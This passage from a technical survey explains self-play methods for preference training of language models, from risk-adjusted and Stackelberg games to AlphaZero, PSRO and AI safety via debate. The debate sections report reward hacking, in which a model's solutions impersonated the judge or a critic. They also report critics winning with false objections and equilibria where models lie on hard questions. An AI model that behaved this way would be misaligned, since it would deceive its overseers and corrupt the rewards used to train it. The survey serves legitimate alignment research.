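The difference is largest when people are almost evenly split. Suppose 51% prefer answer *a* and 49% prefer answer *b*. The ordinary equilibrium policy always answers *a*, so offering two samples repeats the same answer, which loses to *b* 49% of the time. In the three-player game, if users choose at random between identical answers, the equilibrium policy answers *a* 53% of the time and *b* 47%. Users then choose one of its two samples over a competing answer two thirds of the time, whether that answer is *a* or *b*. This addresses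 part of the earlier worry about minorities, but only where users see several answers.

### Weighing the worst cases

An average preference rate can hide bad outcomes. Suppose an opponent gives two responses equally often. The judge prefers y to one of them 90% of the time and to the other 10% of the time, but prefers z to each of them 50% of the time. Both y and z average 50%, so they have the same payoff against this opponent in the ordinary game.

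Horwitz and colleagues replace the average over the opponent's responses with a risk measure, which gives bad outcomes more weight. One such measure, conditional value at risk, averages only the worst outcomes. If a player averages only the worst half, y is worth 10% and z is worth 50%. Another, entropic risk, counts every outcome but increases the weight exponentially as outcomes get worse.

With this change, the players' values no longer have a fixed sum. If one player always gives y, its value for the contest is 10%. Its opponent always faces y, so there is no uncertainty to penalise, and the opponent's value is its ordinary average, 50%. The two values sum to 60% instead of 100%.

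The players remain interchangeable if they use the same risk measure, because they have the same options and evaluate them the same way. Horwitz and colleagues prove that, with KL penalties, the game has a unique equilibrium in which both players use the same policy, so one learner is still enough. Their proof of fast convergence requires a penalty that is strong relative to the distortion from the risk measure. If the players had different attitudes to risk, training would need two policies.

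The experiments used a safety dataset and counted an answer as a win only if a language model preferred it and a separate model rated it less harmful. On the worst eighth of randomly chosen prompts, the best risk-adjusted version won 37.1% of comparisons, against 27.1% for the same method without risk adjustment. These figures come from 100 samples and have standard deviations of about 10 and 12 points. The results in the worst cases are more mixed than the consistent improvement Horwitz and colleagues describe. On the worst quarter of prompts, one of five risk-adjusted versions beat the unadjusted method on all four test sets, by three to seven points. Each of the other four did worse than the unadjusted method on at least one set. The theory doesn't directly predict a gain on these tests, because the game adjusts for variation among the opponent's responses and the tests measure variation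 among prompts.

### Letting one policy answer second

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) has the two players answer in turn. One policy, the Leader, answers the prompt, and a second, the Follower, receives the prompt and that answer before giving its own. The judge compares the two answers. Without penalties, the payoffs still have a constant sum, but swapping the players changes the game because only the Follower receives the other's answer. A policy that solves one role doesn't solve the other, so training has to produce a policy for each.

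In the cycle with majorities of 60%, 70% and 90%, the solution without KL penalties follows by working backwards. Whatever the Leader says, the Follower gives the response that beats it:

| Leader's answer | Follower's reply | Leader's preference rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10% |
| 2 | 1 | 40% |
| 3 | 2 | 30% |

The Leader's best choice is response 2, and the Follower wins 60% of comparisons by replying with response 1. Randomising doesn't help the Leader. The equilibrium mixture of 29%, 57% and 14% guarantees a 50% win rate in the symmetric game, where the opponent has to choose without seeing the response. Here it wins only (2 × 10% + 4 × 40% + 1 × 30%)/7 = 30%, because the Follower sees which response came up and can choose the best reply to it.

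The Leader's fixed answer can change abruptly after a small shift in preferences, although Pásztor and colleagues present it as an advantage where consistency matters. With the rankings of Ana, Ben and Chloe, the Leader's preference rate for a, b or c equals the share of people who rank that answer first. If the shares are 34%, 33% and 33%, the Leader always answers a. If one percentage point then moves from Ana's ranking to Ben's, the Leader always answers b, while the mixture in the symmetric game hardly changes.

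The Follower is useful when a user can ask for another answer. If the three rankings are equally common and a user, Ana, wants a, two independent samples from the symmetric equilibrium include a 56% of the time, and three include it 70% of the time. If the Leader instead picks the first answer at random and the Follower supplies the rest, the chance is 67% after two answers and 100% after three, because each reply moves one step round the cycle. When there is a Condorcet winner instead of a cycle, the Follower's best reply to it is the same response, so asking again doesn't help a user who dislikes it.

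One model plays both roles in training. As the Follower, it receives the first answer and an instruction to improve it. The algorithm updates the Follower with larger steps than the Leader, so the Follower stays close to its best reply as the Leader changes. The convergence guarantee covers only average policies.

The first experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, with a preference model fitted to human ratings. The Leader tied with Nash-MD (50.3%), while the Follower was preferred to Nash-MD 59.4% of the time and to its own Leader 60.5% of the time. The Follower also improved on answers from other models:

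| Model asked to improve the answer | Nash-MD's answers | RLHF's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg Follower | 60.0% | 66.5% |
| Nash-MD | 49.3% | 60.0% |
| RLHF | 36.9% | 40.3% |

The figures are the preference model's average scores for the new answer over the old one. They suggest that a model needs training to improve answers reliably, since Nash-MD's answers did not improve when it was asked to revise them. But every Follower answer requires two generations, and a preference model of the kind used in training judged the results.

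A larger experiment started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that scored 8.8% on length-controlled AlpacaEval. After training, the Leader scored 35.0% and the Follower 44.6%, compared with 33.4% for a DPO model with the same starting point. On IFEval, which uses programs to check whether answers obey explicit instructions, the Follower scored 61.9%, below the Leader's 71.7% and the starting model's 67.5%. The starting model's score fell to 59.9% when it had to revise an answer, so much of the Follower's loss may come from the longer prompt.

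### Self-play against human-written answers

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Zixiang Chen, Yihe Deng and colleagues introduced in 2024, doesn't use a judge. It needs a set of prompts with human-written answers. In each round, the current model π_t writes its own answer to every prompt, and training minimises

−ln σ(β · [ℓ(human answer) − ℓ(model's answer)]),

where ℓ(y) = ln[π(y)/π_t(y)] and β is a positive constant. This is the DPO loss with the human answer as the winner and the previous round's model as the reference. The new model learns to distinguish human answers from the old model's answers by raising the relative probability of the human ones. It then writes the losing answers for the next round. In the multiplayer framework of Wu and colleagues, SPIN is a special case with two players and the current policy as the opponent.

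Training stops improving the model once its answers have the same distribution as the human ones. Suppose people answer a question with "yes" 70% of the time and the model does so 50% of the time. In 35% of pairs, the human says "yes" and the model says "no", and in 15% the reverse is true, so on balance training raises the model's probability of "yes". When the model also says "yes" 70% of the time, each kind of pair makes up 21%, and their effects cancel.

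The same holds for any number of answers. If the two distributions match, either text in a pair is equally likely to be the human answer. If z is the difference between the texts' log-ratios, the two cases together contribute −ln σ(βz) − ln σ(−βz) to the loss. This is smallest when z = 0, so the loss is lowest when the model stays as it is.

SPIN counts as self-play because the model competes with its own earlier version, but it isn't a symmetric preference game. The winner depends on who wrote an answer, not on what it says. If the model reproduces a human answer word for word, its copy still counts as the loser, whereas a preference function would give each copy a one-half probability of winning. The two sides also have different roles. SPIN needs just one policy because the human answers are fixed and only the model learns, while a preference game needs just one because its players are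 symmetric. SPIN aims to imitate the human answers in its dataset, even when people would prefer something else, while a preference game can reward a response that is better than any of them.

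## Symmetric self-play in board games, agent populations and debate

Self-play is older than preference training, and its best-known successes come from board games, where the rules determine the winner. If both players have the same options, the payoffs have the same antisymmetric form as the preference matrix.

### Fictitious play

In 1951 George W. Brown proposed solving zero-sum games by simulating them. In his method, fictitious play, each player looks at how often the opponent has used each option so far and picks the best reply to that mixture. Julia Robinson proved that same year that the average choices approach an equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game. In a symmetric game, simulating one player is enough, for the same reason that one Hedge learner was enough.

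If the first choice in the cycle with majorities of 60%, 70% and 90% is response 1, the best reply is response 3, which is chosen for the next three rounds. Response 2 is then chosen for 18 rounds, and response 1 for ten. After these 32 rounds, the history contains 34% response 1, 56% response 2 and 9% response 3, close to the equilibrium of 29%, 57% and 14%. No response beats this mixture more than 52.5% of the time. However, the latest choice never settles on one response, and the runs get longer, with the next run of response 2 lasting 32 rounds.

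A player who replied only to the latest choice would cycle through responses 1, 3 and 2 forever. Each response's share of its history would approach one third, and that mix is easier to exploit.

### AlphaZero and the first-move advantage

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of the result. In training, the same network plays both sides. Before each move, a search guided by the network runs 800 simulations of how play might continue. The rules determine the result of the game. Training then moves the network's probabilities towards the moves that the search favoured, and its predictions towards the actual results.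 The chess version played 44 million games in nine hours.

AlphaZero always played against its latest version. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, generated games with the best version so far and replaced that version only when a newer one beat it in 55% of their games.

Chess isn't symmetric, because White moves first. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 25 games and drew 25 as White, but won only three and drew 47 as Black. If a draw counts as half a win, AlphaZero scored 75% as White and 53% as Black.

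Alternating colours makes the game symmetric on average. Let V(π, π′) be White's average score minus ½ when π plays White and π′ plays Black. Over both colours, the payoff of π against π′ is

A(π, π′) = ½ · [V(π, π′) − V(π′, π)].

Averaging the payoff over both seats makes it change sign when the two policies are swapped, just as averaging a judge's verdicts over both presentation orders removes its position bias. In AlphaZero's match against Stockfish, the averaged payoff is ½ · [0.25 − (−0.03)] = 0.14, where 0.25 and −0.03 are AlphaZero's and Stockfish's average scores as White, minus ½. This matches AlphaZero's overall score of 64%, which is 0.14 above an even score.

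A board game played as White and Black becomes symmetric if a coin toss decides who plays which colour. A policy then consists of a plan for each colour, and both players choose from the same set of policies. A rival can exploit a flaw in either plan, so a policy is unbeaten only if it plays both colours optimally. The same method makes any two-player zero-sum game symmetric. In matching pennies, for example, the coin toss decides which player wants the pennies to match.

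### Splitting a game into skill and cycles

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, study games whose options are whole agents, such as trained neural networks. The payoff A(v, w) is the probability that agent v beats agent w, minus ½. They prove that every such game is the sum of two parts:

- In the transitive part, each agent has a skill rating f, and the payoff is f(v) − f(w).
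- In the cyclic part, every agent's payoffs against the whole population average zero, so wins against some agents go with losses to others.

*Principal Trade-off Analysis* (2022) uses the name Helmholtz–Hodge decomposition for this split. To calculate it, let each agent's rating be its average payoff against the population, including the tie with itself. Whatever the ratings don't explain is the cyclic part. In the running example, the ratings of responses 1, 2 and 3 are −0.100, +0.033 and +0.067, which gives:

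| Pair | Payoff | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | +0.100 | −0.133 | +0.233 |
| 2 against 3 | +0.200 | −0.033 | +0.233 |
| 3 against 1 | +0.400 | +0.167 | +0.233 |

The equilibrium of the full game gives response 2 a probability of more than one half. The transitive part alone would lead a policy to choose response 3 every time, and the cyclic part alone would give each response a probability of one third.

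Huang and colleagues prove that the split is unique for a given population. If two splits describe the same game, averaging over all opponents removes both cyclic parts, so the two sets of ratings can differ only by a constant.

However, changing the population can change the ratings, just as adding a paraphrase changed the reward scores earlier. In the example, adding a second copy of response 3 would raise response 2's rating above response 3's.

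In a purely transitive game, training against any opponent works, because the only way to do better is to raise one's own rating. But win probabilities usually level off as the gap in skill grows, as in the Bradley–Terry model and the similar Elo ratings used in chess, and Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a much weaker opponent therefore provides almost no signal. An agent with a lead of five points on the Bradley–Terry scale wins 99.3% of games, and a small gain in skill raises its win rate only about 1/38 as much as it would against an equal. Self-play avoids this problem by training the agent against its latest copy, which is equally strong.

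In a cyclic game, beating the latest copy doesn't imply beating earlier ones. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this with the disc game, in which each agent is a point in a disc and

A(v, w) = v₁ · w₂ − v₂ · w₁.

This is the formula of the two-coordinate preference model, up to sign and scale. The agent at the centre ties with every other agent, so it is an equilibrium. An agent at v that trains against a copy of itself improves fastest in the direction (v₂, −v₁), perpendicular to the line from the centre. A step of size η therefore moves the agent around the centre and multiplies its distance from the centre by √(1 + η²). The agent spirals outwards until it reaches the edge, much as the latest Hedge policy circles its equilibrium.

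Zhong, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization*, observed such orbits in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors. To fix this, they train several agents at once and have each agent play the one in the group that is currently hardest for it to beat.

### Training against a population

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), from Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, keep every policy trained so far. Each round has four steps:

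1. Play the stored policies against one another and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Use the table to choose a mixture of the stored policies.
3. Train a new policy to do as well as possible against that mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the collection.

The method is fictitious play if the mixture weights all stored policies equally, and an older algorithm called double oracle if the mixture is the equilibrium of the table. In the running example, double oracle starts with response 1 and adds response 3, the best reply to it. The equilibrium between these two is to always play response 3, so double oracle next adds response 2, the best reply to 3. The table is then complete, and its equilibrium is exactly (2/7, 4/7, 1/7). As Lanctot and colleagues note, the method may have to find every option in the game, as it does in rock-paper-scissors.

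To keep the population varied, Balduzzi and colleagues propose a variant that trains each policy in the equilibrium mixture only against members that it beats or ties with. If rock trains against paper, it becomes more like scissors, and the differences between the agents shrink.

Balduzzi and colleagues tested this variant in Colonel Blotto, where players secretly divide ten coins among three areas and the higher bid wins each area, and in a related game called Differentiable Lotto. With equal training budgets, it produced the strongest populations in both games, and self-play did worst. But this comparison counted only the final self-play agent. When they kept all the self-play agents as a population, self-play slightly outperformed the PSRO versions based on equal weights and on the equilibrium in Blotto, but remained last in Lotto. Part of the variant's advantage over self-play therefore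 comes from keeping old agents.

Preference training for language models rarely keeps a population of policies, partly because of the computation required. Each new member needs its own training run, and Lanctot and colleagues warn that it may have to relearn basic behaviour from scratch. The table of pairwise comparisons also grows with the square of the number of policies. Comparing 20 language models on the 805 AlpacaEval instructions, with each pair judged in both orders, would take about 306,000 calls to the judge.

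A population is also less necessary here. A language model randomises its outputs, so one policy can represent a mixture that would otherwise need several deterministic agents. If preferences between policies are nearly transitive, as the results for Nash Prox, Online IPO and Online DPO suggested, training against old opponents adds little. Some methods instead store a short history, such as SPO's queue of recent trajectories or the past policies in multiplayer Nash preference optimisation.

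### Debate as a game between two copies

In a preference game, the judge has to evaluate two responses without help. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes letting the players criticise each other, so that people can supervise systems that know more than they do. Two copies of a model receive a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the copy that gave the most true and useful information. Self-play trains each copy to maximise its chance of winning.

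"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know every argument about both places, because each player has a reason to raise the strongest point against the other.

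Debate can greatly extend what a judge can check. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a million, and also states how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and Bob picks that half. After about 20 such steps, they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, a judge limited to fast computations can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes finding the winner of a board game of limited length. They describe AlphaZero as a debate in which the rules of Go replace the human judge. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes, conversely, that any two-player zero-sum game can serve as a debate about who would win it, but adds that few problems come in that form.

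The debate experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels of each image, and it identified 59.4% of digits correctly when the pixels were random. An honest player and a liar each named a digit and then took turns revealing pixels. The honest player won 88.9% of debates overall, 90.4% when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first, so players need to alternate who moves first, as in chess. A search algorithm chose the pixels, so the experiment didn't test whether training leads to honesty.

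### Symmetry and truth

In a symmetric debate with alternating turns, as in the preference game, one model can play both sides, and each side wins half the time at equilibrium. Both sides may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

But the payoffs are antisymmetric for any judge, even one who always believes the more confident speaker. Suppose each player can either be honest or tell the best available lie, and honesty beats the lie with probability q. The equilibrium is honest if q is above one half and dishonest if q is below it. For example, suppose a judge favours the honest player 95% of the time on nine tenths of questions and 45% of the time on the remaining, difficult ones. This judge is right in 90% of debates between an honest player and a liar, yet a model that can recognise the difficult questions learns to lie on all of them, because neither copy can gain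 by telling the truth while the other lies.

Irving and colleagues base their debate proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say that only experiments can show whether this is true. One of their worries is that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) replaces the human judge with a formal procedure. For problems with a suitable procedure, the player who argues for the correct answer always has the higher expected payoff, even with limited computing power. In this version, one player argues for "yes" and the other for "no", so the game isn't symmetric. The guarantee comes from how the procedure checks the arguments.

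### Results of debate training

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on reading questions with two possible answers. Each debater had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so both sides had the same chance of winning on average. The researchers found that training the debaters made the judge more accurate.

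In the largest test so far, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The model played both Alice, who solves the problem, and Bob, who criticises the solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward r was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was 1 − r. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results. In one control run, Alice trained without a critic, and in another, a program checked her answers.

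| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Program that checks answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the other two methods. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with debate, but without a critic it fell as Alice learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training without a critic, about 90% of her solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic.

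The payoffs are constant-sum, but the game isn't symmetric, because Bob can't offer a solution. In early trials without a word limit, Bob wrote long critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words and think that a critic will exploit the judge by default without such limits. They saw no clear cycles when they matched players from different points in training, but these points were only 5% of the run apart, so they could have missed a slow cycle.

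Other results are less favourable. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with false objections. Kenton's group suspects that the problems used in that study were too easy for the starting model. It also reports that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that debate without training helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The type of judge may matter too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports its finding in its title, and that finding makes weak AI judges a doubtful stand-in for people.

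### Self-play on language games

In games played through text, a program can determine the winner, so training doesn't need a judge. The aim is usually to improve reasoning in general, not to find the game's equilibrium.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained one model to play both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. Self-play raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, from 34.0% to 44.5% across eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning. Training it to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised the score to only 39.7%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, gained two points from self-play.

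Liu and colleagues correct for the first-move advantage by subtracting each side's average result from its result in each game. If the player who moves first wins 70% of games and loses the rest, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, its average is +0.4 and the second player's is −0.4. A win then counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after about 200 training steps.

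*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to invent 26 more games, which together with the three originals grew to 336 variants. Fixed code assigns the rewards, so every game is zero-sum. A mistake in the rest of the program could still change who wins, so a second model writes its own version of the program from the same description, and the game is dropped if the two versions ever give different results.

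On a different set of 13 tests, imitating a larger model's games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 45.5% to 62.5%, and self-play then raised it to 64.9%. Imitation therefore accounts for 17.0 of the 19.4 points gained. Imitating the same larger model on an equal amount of reasoning data without games raised the score to 60.8%, so much of the improvement doesn't depend on games.

### How errors in the payoffs change the equilibrium

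| Setting | What decides the winner | Possible error | Effect on the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | Rules in a program | A programming mistake | Optimal play of a different game |
| Agent populations | Matches between stored agents | Chance results, missing agents | A mixture that a missing agent may beat |
| Preference training | People or a judge model | A bias, such as favouring length | More of the responses that the judge overrates |
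| Debate | A judge who reads the arguments | Belief in a persuasive falsehood | Dishonesty on questions where lies usually win |

In all four settings, small payoff errors lower the guaranteed win rate only slightly. If every payoff is within ε of its true value, the equilibrium policy of the faulty game still wins at least ½ − ε of contests under the true payoffs. The policy wins at least half of contests under the faulty payoffs, and because its win rate is an average of payoffs, correcting them changes it by at most ε. Errors of up to five percentage points therefore leave a guaranteed win rate of 45%, even if the policy is completely different from the equilibrium of the true game.

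The guarantee requires the error to be small on every pair of responses. A small average error isn't enough, as with Best-of-Nash. If a judge wrongly prefers one bad response to every alternative, the equilibrium policy always gives that response. No one can check a judge on every possible response, whereas the rules of chess are short enough to test thoroughly.

Debate gives the opponent a reason to point out such errors. Kenton and colleagues also tried a version without a critic, in which the judge compared two of the model's solutions, as in preference training. The model learned to exploit the judge even faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time.
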